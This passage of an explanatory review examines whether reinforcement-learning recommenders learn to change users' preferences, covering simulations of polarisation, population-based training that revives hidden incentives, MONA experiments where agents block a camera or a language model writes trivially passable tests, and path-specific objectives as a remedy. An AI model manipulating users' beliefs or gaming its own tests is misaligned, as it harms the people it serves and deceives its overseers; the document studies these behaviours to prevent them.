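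In a rough calculation for this user, the baseline would get about 11.7 clicks if it always identified her side correctly. The learned policy would get about 11.4 if its eight exploratory steps were half left-wing and half centrist items. A recommender that explored in the same way and then showed only left-wing items would get 10.8. The first two figures are close partly because both policies polarise her. The baseline is a fair measure of how well a simple policy can do, but not of how many clicks an agent would get if it didn't change its users' politics.

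### Paying for different kinds of click

Sparr's thesis came out of Kasirzadeh and Evans's work but examines whether someone could train a recommender to move users in a chosen direction. On his scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), about 55 per cent of users have starting positions drawn from a bell curve centred on −0.5, and the rest from a flatter one centred on 0.3. No user starts beyond 0.8 in either direction.

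The agent chooses among seven categories of content, from far left to far right, and sees its last 100 recommendations and which of them the user clicked on. A session ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the user leaves. Sparr used a deep Q-network, which estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of storing them in a table.

He trained three agents that differed only in which clicks earned them a point. The first earned a point for any click, the second only for clicks on far-left or far-right items, and the third only for clicks on lean-left, centre or lean-right items. For comparison, he added a recommender that picks at random and a hand-written rule. The rule spends 25 steps sampling the categories, favouring those with more clicks, and from then on always shows the category with the highest click rate. Sparr tested all five on the same 1,000 users:

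| Recommender | Click rate | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Paid for any click | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Paid for extreme clicks only | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Paid for moderate clicks only | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The agent rewarded for any click behaved much like the hand-written rule. It sampled a few categories to learn the user's views, then recommended content close to them. On average it recommended no far-left or far-right items, even to users at the extremes, and it lost clicks and users there as a result. It still lost fewer users overall than the hand-written rule. Sparr suggests this was probably because it spent less time on profiling. Keeping users matters a lot in a long session, since a user who stays for all 500 steps clicks about 300 times.

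This agent did change its users' beliefs, which ended up clustered around two peaks, near −0.5 and 0.25, with no far-right users left. Sparr points out that one could call this polarisation because the average distance between users grew, although extreme views became rarer. But the hand-written rule, which does no planning, also clustered its users, into seven narrow groups. Users in this simulation drift towards whatever matches them, so a recommender that serves each user well will gather them into clusters whether or not it has learned about this drift.

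The clustering benefits the agent somewhat. Each category covers a band 2/7 wide, and the simulation places items at random within it. A user in the middle of a band is on average 0.07 away from its items, while a user at the edge is 0.14 away, so she clicks more once she has moved to the middle. But the agent gets these extra clicks just by showing her the category that already suits her best. It never has to give up a click now for more clicks later, and a myopic agent would move her in the same way.

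The agent rewarded for extreme clicks did have to make such sacrifices, and it learned to make them. It moved most users to around −0.8 or 0.8. It first showed lean-left users several lean-left items and then more extreme content, because in this simulation a user's beliefs hardly move until she has clicked a few times. It also showed far-left items to some lean-right users. Sparr's formula implies that this pushed them further right, where the agent can earn its reward, because a far-left item is more than 1 away from such a user and so repels her. Sparr, however, writes that it nudged them to the left. Users in the centre had the furthest to move, and close to half of them quit.

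Sparr's third agent gathered users around −0.25, 0 and 0.25. It moved far-right users inwards in stages, showing them right-wing items first and lean-right items once they were likely enough to click on those. Its click rate was the lowest of the trained agents. Sparr explains that it could not use repulsion. He is right, because pushing a user at 0.7 towards the centre would take an item beyond 1.7, and the scale ends at 1. A moderating agent can therefore only attract users, whereas a polarising agent can also repel them.

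### The value of an extreme user

The agent rewarded for any click more likely failed to polarise users because there was little for it to discover than because its neural network was not good enough to find a long strategy. The other two agents used the same kind of network and learned to move users over many steps when the reward required it. They did train for longer, for a million episodes, whereas Sparr stopped the first agent after 150,000 iterations because it was no longer improving.

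In Sparr's simulation, the probability of a click is

P = P_max × σ(o/|d|)ˢ,

where d is the distance between user and item, o is the user's open-mindedness, s controls how quickly interest falls off with distance, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Take o = 0.2 and s = 3 for illustration. An item 0.05 away from the user then has 95 per cent of the maximum probability, and an item 0.2 away has 39 per cent. The same figures apply to a user at 0 and a user at 0.7, because the formula has no term for where the user herself stands. Once the recommender has found suitable items for her, it gains nothing more by changing her politics.

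In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, a polarised user clicks more often even though the items match her no better than before, so the agent receives more reward for the rest of the session.

Sparr's table allows a direct check of this explanation. The agent rewarded for extreme clicks moved most of its users close to the ends of the scale, and its overall click rate was 0.59. The agent rewarded for any click kept users away from the ends and reached 0.60. Some of the first agent's clicks came while it was still moving users, so the figures don't isolate the click rate of extreme users, but they show no sign that those users clicked more often.

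One can also swap the two assumptions on paper. If the cap in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation were 0.4 instead of 0.75, the strong-left user's click probability could never rise, and showing her right-wing items would only lose the agent clicks. If Sparr's P_max rose towards the ends of the scale, the agent rewarded for any click would have some reason to do what the polarising agent did. Running both versions would be a better test, because the two simulations also differ in their learning algorithms, session lengths and whether users can leave. So far, the explanation rests on the formulas and Sparr's click rates, not on an experiment that changed one factor at a time.

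### What tampering requires

Tampering needs a reachable user state that pays more than the present one, by enough to cover the cost of getting there. To put this in symbols, let v be the number of clicks per step that the agent can expect from the user as she is, and v′ the number it could expect after changing her. The change takes m steps, during which she supplies only c clicks per step, and h steps remain in all. If nobody leaves, tampering pays when

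(h − m)(v′ − v) > m(v − c).

The left side is the gain after the change, and the right side is the loss on the way. For the strong-left user with p = 1.1, the gain is 23 × 0.35 = 8.05 clicks and the loss is 7 × 0.3 = 2.1. The difference, 5.95, equals the gap between 17.95 clicks and 12. For Sparr's agent rewarded for any click, v′ is about the same as v, so the left side is close to zero however long the session lasts. His agent rewarded only for extreme clicks earns very little from a moderate user if her preferences stay the same, so changing them can be worthwhile even if it takes many steps and loses reward along the way.

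In a long session, an agent can gain from changing a user's preferences even if she clicks only slightly more often afterwards. Suppose a session has 500 steps, a user normally averages 0.6 clicks per step, and changing her preferences takes 50 steps, during which she averages 0.4. The agent gets more clicks overall if she then averages more than 0.622 per step. If one user in twenty leaves at the end of those 50 steps because of what the agent showed her, the agent loses those users' later clicks, and the threshold rises to 0.655, which more than doubles the improvement the agent needs over the normal rate of 0.6.

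Tampering can increase engagement even when clicks depend only on the match between user and item. Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, studied a recommender that has to show the same item to everyone, like a television channel choosing its next story. Opinions run from 0 to 1, users influence one another, and engagement falls with the squared distance between each user and the item. One version of the recommender shows the average of the current opinions. The other has an exact model of how opinions evolve and plans up to 50 steps ahead.

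In 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, the planner always did slightly better than the simple version. Sprenger and colleagues then built a small network in which one user's opinion stayed fixed at 0. The other five users started between 0.59 and 0.83 and ignored that user. In this network, the planner's sum of the squared distances ended up 57 per cent lower than the simple version's, and the planner moved opinions 24.9 per cent further on average.

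No single item could suit both the radical and the other users, and the radical would not move, so the planner moved the others towards him. Each user's engagement still depended only on how well the item matched them, but users who agree are easier to match. Sparr's agent did not face this problem because it chose items for each user separately and had items for every position. A recommender that lacks items for some positions might face it, because it could gain by moving users towards the items it has.

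Sprenger and colleagues doubt that a real system could match the planner's advantage, because it would need to know how stubborn each user is. Results from their random networks also confirm that a large change in users is poor evidence of planning. In the most sparsely connected networks, the largest shift in any user's opinion was 92.5 per cent under the planner and 91.6 per cent under the simple version, which ignores the future. The average shift in those networks was only 0.5 per cent.

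At the other extreme are models in which stronger opinions always produce more engagement. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, measure engagement as the user's opinion multiplied by the position of the recommendation. A perfectly matched item yields 1 unit of engagement from a user at 1 but 4 units from a user at 2. A planner with this objective can always increase engagement by making opinions stronger, so only penalties can limit how far it pushes them.

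Mariano and Frasca therefore ask how large the costs have to be. Their designer subtracts penalties for polarised opinions, for opinions that stray from where they would settle without the recommender, and for strong recommendations. With one user and one topic, let a be the weight on engagement, b the combined weight of the first two penalties and k the weight of the third. The best policy is sure to keep opinions stable if

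b > a²/(4k).

If b and k are both 1, for instance, the weight on engagement must be below 2. Because a is squared, doubling the weight on engagement requires a penalty on opinions four times as large, unless the designer also penalises strong recommendations more heavily. If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds. Mariano and Frasca construct cases in which the optimal policy lets opinions grow without limit, and one in which no optimal policy exists because the recommender can always do slightly better. Unlimited growth is possible only because their opinion scale is unbounded, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's cap stops the agent from gaining any more once a user has reached 0.75.

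The condition also bears on Kasirzadeh and Evans's broader conclusion that a recommender will almost unavoidably be able to learn tampering if it earns its reward from engagement and takes future rewards into account. What it shows users affects their preferences, which in turn affect its reward. To prevent this, a designer would have to drop engagement from the reward, which Kasirzadeh and Evans think no commercial platform would do, or give up planning ahead, which is the point of using reinforcement learning.

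But by their own account, an agent needs both the ability to influence preferences and a reason to do so. The two causal links give it the ability, but they give it a reason only if it can bring about a preference that yields more reward than the current one. In Sparr's simulation both links exist, yet the agent rewarded for any click had almost nothing to gain from pushing users to the extremes. So the argument shows that such recommenders may have an incentive to tamper, and how often they do depends on how much reward they get from users whose preferences have changed.

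Kasirzadeh and Evans themselves describe a case that would meet the condition. Posts about a certain singer attract unusually high engagement, perhaps because her fans like to talk to one another in the comments. A recommender might then learn to show these posts to people with no interest in her, since some of them will become fans and engage more afterward. Whether this increases engagement overall depends on how many people become fans, how many posts that takes, how many users give up in the meantime, and how much more a new fan engages than before. The last figure matters especially, because people who become fans on their own may be more talkative than those converted by a recommender.

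## Which learning algorithms find the strategy

An agent may never learn to change its users' preferences even when it could gain by doing so, partly because of its learning algorithm. To see how much the algorithm matters, Krueger and colleagues trained learners that should have ignored future rewards. Some still gave up immediate reward to get more later.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, whether or not any learner finds it. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" from other learners. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way.

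A recommender scored on predicting clicks, for instance, has an incentive to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict. That incentive stays hidden from an algorithm that never learns how its recommendations affect who comes back. Even when training reveals the incentive, an algorithm may not pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which articles drive users away, or because it can raise its score more by changing the interests of those who stay.

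The obvious way to hide such incentives is to make the agent myopic. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who hates conspiracy content until he has seen some. Showing it to him earns −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to keep showing it. A myopic agent has only the −100 to go on, because later rewards do not enter the sum it maximises, so it should leave Bob alone. (If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when they meet, it will happily keep him one.)

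Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove a general version of this in *MONA* (2025). An ordinary RL agent has an instrumental control incentive over all later states and rewards, meaning it could score higher by influencing them. An agent optimised only for the present step has no such incentive.

Hiding an incentive from an algorithm removes a reason to change users, but the algorithm can still change them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns which items suit which users. This one assumes that users' tastes stay fixed, but its recommendations affect them. The proof in *MONA* assumes that the whole training process is myopic, and setting the discount rate to 0 doesn't guarantee this.

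### A game against one's past self

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of too little training or bad luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these "unit tests", after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code.

Their RL test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and it earns:

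| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more on the present step, but having cooperated on the previous step adds 1. As a result, an agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation resembles showing a user something she dislikes to get more clicks later. A myopic agent should defect, and an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

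The plain learner has a single adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. It uses a discount rate of 0 and learns by REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Learners of this kind almost always passed.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. After every interval of T steps, PBT replaces the worst-scoring 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly alters the learning rates. A learner's score is its reward on the last step of the interval. The payoffs and the discount rate stayed the same, but agents in large populations now often failed. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, failures were more common in the larger ones, which are more likely to contain an exceptional cooperator. Failures were also more common with shorter intervals, which give PBT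 more chances to copy such a learner.

A similar test involves no reinforcement learning. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best guesses are 0 and 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses its randomness on the next step. Guessing 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error, so the trick lowers the overall error whenever it removes a variance larger than that. Plain gradient descent did not learn the trick, but with PBT and a large population, learners often did. A recommender that only predicts clicks, without RL, may therefore also learn to make its users predictable if something selects among many versions of it.

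### How a myopic learner comes to cooperate

One explanation is that PBT selects over a longer period than the learners optimise for. Suppose the interval is ten steps. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability q has an expected reward of (q − 1)/2 on the last step. Learners that cooperate more therefore score better, because they are more likely to have cooperated on the step before as well. Each learner's own updates push it towards defection, but PBT keeps copying the learners that have moved least in that direction.

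To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second layer of REINFORCE that adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared again, but only when T was greater than 1.

However, PBT produced cooperation even at T = 1, when its time horizon is no longer than the learners'. This is likely because past and present actions are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so its present reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation, and PBT credits the learner's current policy for it.

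Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2 because it cooperated on the previous step, so PBT copies it over another learner. On the next step, the new defector also earns 1/2 because its defection follows cooperation, but the original now follows its own defection and earns −1/2. PBT replaces the original with a copy of the new one, which changes nothing because both defect. If no other learner switches, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, so PBT starts to replace the defectors with cooperators. All five cooperate again after the fifth round of copying.

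The same correlation can mislead Q-learning without a population. With a discount rate of 0, Q-learning's estimate for each action is an average of the rewards that have followed it. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But the agent's previous action depends on the same estimates as its present one. In the experiment, the agent took the action with the higher estimate, except on the 10 per cent of steps when it chose at random.

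Suppose the agent has mostly been cooperating. A random defection earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. If that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly, but each defection after the first earns −1/2. The estimate for defecting then falls, and the agent goes back to cooperating.

In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It failed in this way in ten of a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, and the failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. In the failing runs, the agent's value estimates for both actions stayed around −0.07. In the other runs, they settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, because an agent that hardly ever cooperates twice in a row never learns the value of steady cooperation.

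The Q-learning agent failed the test only when Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2, and set its starting state as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, it always learned to defect, and so passed the test. The result shows that a myopic Q-learner can fail, but it is weak evidence that one would do so in ordinary use. The PBT failures occurred without any such setup.

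A company that runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is doing something like PBT by hand. It selects for engagement over the whole month, even if each version was trained only to get the next click. In the unit tests, the effect was strongest with large populations and frequent copying, so it would probably be modest with a handful of versions and one selection a month. The risk would probably be greater if the company automated the process and ran it on many versions.

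### From the unit tests to a news feed

Krueger and colleagues next tried PBT in their news environment, where users grow more interested in whatever the recommender puts at the top. The recommender is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and it learns only to predict which article the user will click. Each trial had 20 learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and all starting with the same mix of users. In the PBT condition, the most accurate learners replaced the least accurate every ten steps. They ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using the same random seeds.

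With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues ran the trials long enough to reach that point to rule out the extra change being temporary.

But a recommender might change its users faster simply because it is better at recommending. In this environment, loyalty grows with a user's interest in the top article, so a learner that quickly finds the right articles will quickly build a loyal group. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared PBT with plain training at equal accuracy. Below about 60 per cent accuracy, PBT was associated with less change in users than plain training, and above that level it was associated with more. They infer that only fairly strong learners can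 exploit the incentive.

Timing may explain part of this pattern. PBT reaches modest accuracy earlier, so its users have had less time to drift, which would make the change look small at low accuracy. Timing would not explain the larger change at high accuracy, which is the better evidence that selection favoured learners that changed their users. Still, comparing learners at equal accuracy is awkward, because a narrower set of users is also easier to predict.

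### Swapping environments

If learners cooperate because they later receive the benefit, one remedy is to make sure a different learner receives it. Krueger and colleagues call their version context swapping. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If N is greater than the interval T, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

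In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner takes over that copy. Cooperators therefore fall behind defectors, and PBT stops copying them. Swapping also breaks the misleading correlation in the Q-learners' data, since the previous action in each copy now belongs to another learner. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain training in most settings, and no Q-learner ended up cooperating most of the time. The main exception was PBT with ten learners and an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

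In the news environment, swapping did not noticeably reduce the speed or extent of the change under PBT. Without PBT, it mainly made the recommenders learn worse. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies diverge. After a while, one copy may have mostly sports readers and another mostly politics readers, so the best recommendations for one are wrong for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the copies can differ only in the last action taken, so a learner can move between them without relearning anything.

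This is a serious limitation for real platforms, whose users differ at least as much as those copies do. Randomly moving users between versions of a recommender would keep the groups more similar, but each version would then serve some users whom other versions had changed.

### Bandits and habit-forming users

A recommender can push simulated users towards compulsive social media use without planning ahead. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (Bolis, Livella and colleagues, 2025) models the recommender as a multi-armed bandit, which keeps a running average of the reward from each kind of content and gives more weight to recent results. The simulated users also learn, combining habit with planning, and a user counts as "addicted" if she fails to follow the best long-run policy for her. Averaging over 900 simulations for each setting, Bolis and colleagues found that the bandit could identify which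 of four kinds of content users found most rewarding and so steer them towards addictive behaviour.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When a single bandit recommender earned reward only for engagement, most users who found the majority of the content highly addictive became addicted, while those who found most of it non-addictive gradually left the platform. Adding a second bandit, rewarded when users stayed away from content, reduced addiction, but over time many users left altogether. Balanced use became more stable when both bandits learned from every interaction.

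The users' susceptibility to addictive content is an assumption here, and the bandits needed no strategy to exploit it. A running average can also credit an item with the effect of earlier ones, much as myopic Q-learning did. In the earlier example, a reader's appetite for outrage grows with each outrage story she sees. If a bandit shows her five such stories while exploring, her probability of clicking on the next one reaches 0.7, compared with 0.4 for local news. From then on, outrage brings more clicks at every step, and the bandit will switch to it once its running average for outrage exceeds its average for local news.

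### Training for long-term value

Some recommenders now aim at later reward directly, so the incentive is revealed to them by design. What they gain by it need not come from changing anyone's tastes. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who leave for good after an item they dislike:

| Content | Chance that type 1 likes it | Chance that type 2 likes it | Expected liked items per user |
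|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.55 |
| Category 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 4.01 |

A myopic recommender shows category 2, which 80 per cent of users like on the first showing. The best long-run policy is always to show category 1, although this immediately drives away nine in ten type 2 users. Type 1 users enjoy 19 items on average before they leave, which more than makes up for the loss. This example, calculated from known probabilities, shows an incentive to change the user base. It does not establish how readily a learning algorithm would find the policy.

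Training for long-term reward can also succeed on data from real users. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trained a recommender on logged data to maximise its discounted reward over a whole session. The recommender scored higher than supervised alternatives on every estimate of its performance if deployed. But those estimates rely on a learned model of user feedback, and a higher return could come from matching users' preferences better, from changing those preferences or from errors in the model. Offline training also makes it harder for an agent to learn to manipulate preferences if the logs contain few examples of the sequence of recommendations needed to do so.

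Simulated training raises a similar difficulty. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* uses a simulator that updates the user's state during the session, and treats reward per step as a measure of how well a recommender satisfies the user's preferences. If those preferences can change, reward per step might rise because they have become easier to satisfy.

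The experiments in *MONA* isolate the effect of the horizon better, although they involve no recommender. In one, an agent on a grid is meant to push a single block into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the block there. Each block adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent can push in two blocks if it first blocks the camera's view, and this increases its total reward when it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for a range of horizons. With a horizon of one step and good advice about which moves were useful, the agent did the task as intended, but with longer horizons it learned to block the camera.

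Farquhar and colleagues found the same contrast with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary RL, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. The myopic version earned less reward but wrote better code, as judged by separate tests. They trained each version with ten random seeds, and both versions tried the cheating strategy during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it. A neural network trained by RL can therefore learn to use one step to make the next step's reward easier to get, though tampering with a user's preferences usually takes many more steps.

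A myopic agent needs some other source of foresight to do anything useful over several steps. In *MONA*, an overseer provides this by rewarding each action according to how useful it looks for the future, without waiting to see what happens. When Farquhar and colleagues instead scored an action by letting a frozen copy of the agent finish the task and measuring the result, agents quickly learned multi-step cheating again. A recommender's designers could make the same mistake by rewarding each recommendation with a forecast of the user's total engagement over the next month. If the forecast is based on what happened to users after similar recommendations, it will include any clicks gained by changing those users, and a discount rate of 0 will not stop the agent from learning to change them.

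## Telling an incentive from a side effect

A recommender may learn to change users' preferences to get later clicks, or it may change them only as a side effect. The size of the change is not enough to distinguish these cases. One way to tell them apart is to work out on paper whether the agent could gain from the change. Another is to train a second agent that has no influence on preferences and see whether it behaves differently.

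### From recommendation to preference to click

A causal influence diagram shows what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond shows a direct effect, while an arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

In the diagram that Kasirzadeh and Evans draw for a recommender, each recommendation affects the record of what the user has seen and clicked on, and this record determines the reward. Designers want the agent to use this path:

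recommendation → click → reward.

The user's hidden preferences add another:

recommendation → later preferences → later click → later reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if such a path runs from its decision through the variable to its reward. They define the incentive by a comparison. It exists for a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*,

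E_π*[ U(X_d) | o ] ≠ E_π*[ U | o ].

Here U is the total reward and o is what the agent has observed. U(X_d) is the total reward the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else stayed the same.

For the reader whose appetite for outrage grows with each outrage story, the best policy over six stories is to show only outrage, which brings an expected 2.7 clicks. If her appetite had stayed at 0.2, where local news would have left it, the same six stories would bring an expected 1.2 clicks. Because the two figures differ, the agent has an incentive to influence her appetite. Over five stories, showing only local news is also optimal. The clicks from that policy don't depend on her appetite for outrage, so the agent has no incentive to influence it.

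The diagram has the same kinds of arrow in both cases. A missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs also cannot show which incentives are stronger. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that an agent has an "instrumental goal" to influence preferences if the path exists and the influence would also raise the agent's expected reward. Under their first definition, tampering is learnable if the agent has such a goal for the user's preferences at any step.

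Side effects do not count as incentives under these definitions. Suppose a feed is rewarded for at most one click from each visitor, and no visitor returns. The feed may change a visitor's preferences, but her new preferences cannot affect its reward.

### Cutting the link

An agent can have an incentive that makes no difference to what it does. Suppose the reader starts out clicking on outrage stories with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. Her growing preference for outrage raises the agent's expected clicks over six of these stories from 3.0 to 3.9. But the agent would show her outrage even if her preference stayed the same, because 0.5 is already higher than the 0.4 for local news.

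Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition is meant to pick out the cases where the influence changes the learned policy. The algorithm exploits tampering if π(s) ≠ π′(s) in at least one state s, where π is the learned policy and π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced without that influence.

Nobody can remove the influence on a real platform, but a simulator needs only a small change to its code. The definition then becomes a procedure:

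1. Make a copy of the simulator in which the user's preferences ignore what the recommender shows. They can still change for other reasons.
2. Train the same algorithm in both versions, with the same settings and many random seeds.
3. Run all the trained policies in the original version, on the same users, and record what they recommend and how far preferences move.
4. Check whether the two groups of policies differ by more than the policies within each group do.

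The third step separates the two kinds of change. Agents from the copy could never learn that they could influence users, so any change they cause in the original version is a side effect. If agents trained in the original cause more change, the extra is due to what they learned about their influence. However, agents from the copy may behave erratically when they encounter records they rarely saw in training, such as those of a user who has become very partisan.

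The seeds matter because agents trained with different seeds can learn different behavior. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, only ten of 30 Q-learners ended up cooperating, so an experimenter who trained just one would probably have missed the cooperation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their agent only with random and bandit-like recommenders. They did not train the second agent that their definition describes, which would have had the same training without the link.

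The copy has to be in place before training starts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a trained policy does not adapt when an experimenter cuts the link after training. That test can show how much of the policy's reward depends on changed preferences, but not whether training without those changes would have produced a different policy. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, and proposes this adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence.

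### Where the definition misfires

Taken literally, the second definition counts almost any agent as exploiting tampering. Suppose two items are equally good in each of 20 states, and training picks between them by chance. Two runs of the same algorithm in the same simulator would agree in all 20 states only about once in a million times. Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent can encounter far more states, many of which it hardly ever visits, so chance differences are practically certain. Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that an agent always breaks ties in the same order. An experimenter can't assume that about a training run, and should instead compare how often each group of agents picks an item in the states that users reach.

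A more serious problem is that a policy can respond to its influence in a way that helps users. In the example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, an agent with a long horizon avoids clickbait because of its effect on users, but would show it if clickbait had no such effect. Because the two policies differ, the agent that protects its users counts as exploiting tampering. The definition doesn't depend on harm or the direction of the change, so an experimenter also needs to look at what happened to the users.

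An agent can also change its users a great deal without counting as manipulative under the definition. The reader who starts at 0.5 ends up at 0.7, the ceiling, whether or not the agent learns about influence. This is the right result if the concern is whether the agent has learned to manipulate, but it offers little reassurance about what happens to the reader.

### Rewarding clicks from unchanged users

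One way to remove the incentive is to cut the path from preferences to reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The agent would then still be rewarded for finding posts that suit her, but not for changing her opinions.

This only works if the model predicts what the original user would have clicked on. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts that users see individually, so that it doesn't learn the effects of earlier posts. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually train such models on past clicks. In that case, users' reactions to recommendations affect the model, the model affects the reward, and the agent's policy again depends on how its recommendations change people. The diagram looks the same however the designers built the model, and Kenton and colleagues conclude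 that it is a reliable guide to incentives only if nothing affects the rules behind its arrows, apart from the agent's own policy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans have a different objection. If a user becomes interested in politics on her own, a recommender that relies on a model of her old preferences will keep showing her too little political content.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea in a way that partly meets this objection. They divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent's reward for an action a is then

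U(a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the course the delicate part Z would have taken under a default action ā. The agent gets credit for the clicks that its choices bring from a user whose preferences followed this baseline course. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate it:

- A fixed baseline holds preferences where they are now.
- A state baseline applies a rule for how preferences tend to develop by themselves.
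- A policy baseline simulates how preferences would develop under a recommender that the designer trusts.

The choice can matter a lot. The following figures assume a reader who starts at 0.2 and a designer who scores a whole 20-story session in advance. The state baseline assumes that the reader's appetite for outrage grows by 0.01 per story whatever she sees. The policy baseline is a feed that picks between the two kinds of story at random.

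| How the score treats her appetite for outrage | Expected clicks, local news only | Expected clicks, outrage only |
|---|---|---|
| As it really develops | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| Fixed baseline | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| State baseline | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Policy baseline | 8.0 | 11.0 |

With the policy baseline, outrage still scores highest. The agent gains nothing by changing the reader, but the random feed would have given her a taste for outrage anyway, and the score is calculated using that taste. A random feed is a poor choice of trusted recommender when half of what it shows is outrage. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which also compares preferences with how they would develop under a reference policy, notes that the appropriate baseline depends on cultural and developmental context.

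The general method of Farquhar and colleagues restarts the baseline from the user's actual state at each decision. With this method, the agent in this example would show local news under any of the three baselines, as long as the user's actual appetite for outrage stayed below 0.4. Restarting the baseline also lets the agent adapt to changes it did not seek, so if a user becomes interested in politics on her own, the agent will show her more of it.

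But an agent with a path-specific objective will also take advantage of its own accidents. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push the person into a river. The short path then earns 10, whereas the long way earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way, because its reward is calculated as if the person stays put. But if it sometimes acts at random and happens to push the person into the river, it takes the short path.

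Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable flexibility in many cases, but it is more worrying when the agent is choosing stories for a reader. If the agent happens to show her three outrage stories while exploring at random, her probability of clicking on the next one rises to 0.5. The agent will then show her outrage stories at every step, which raises the probability to 0.7. It therefore enlarges an accidental change in her preferences, even though it has no incentive to change them.

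### Less drift, but not none

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' news environment, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they assumed that a recommender may fairly build loyalty by serving people well. Each run lasted 2,000 steps and again used population-based training, which copies the best recommenders over the worst. They repeated each condition with 100 random seeds.

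The path-specific objective changed only the score used to decide which recommenders to copy. In the fixed version, Farquhar and colleagues computed this score as if users still had their original interests. In the state version, they assumed that each user type's preference for its favourite kind of article grew slightly at every step. In the policy version, they simulated the interests users would have had if articles had been recommended at random.

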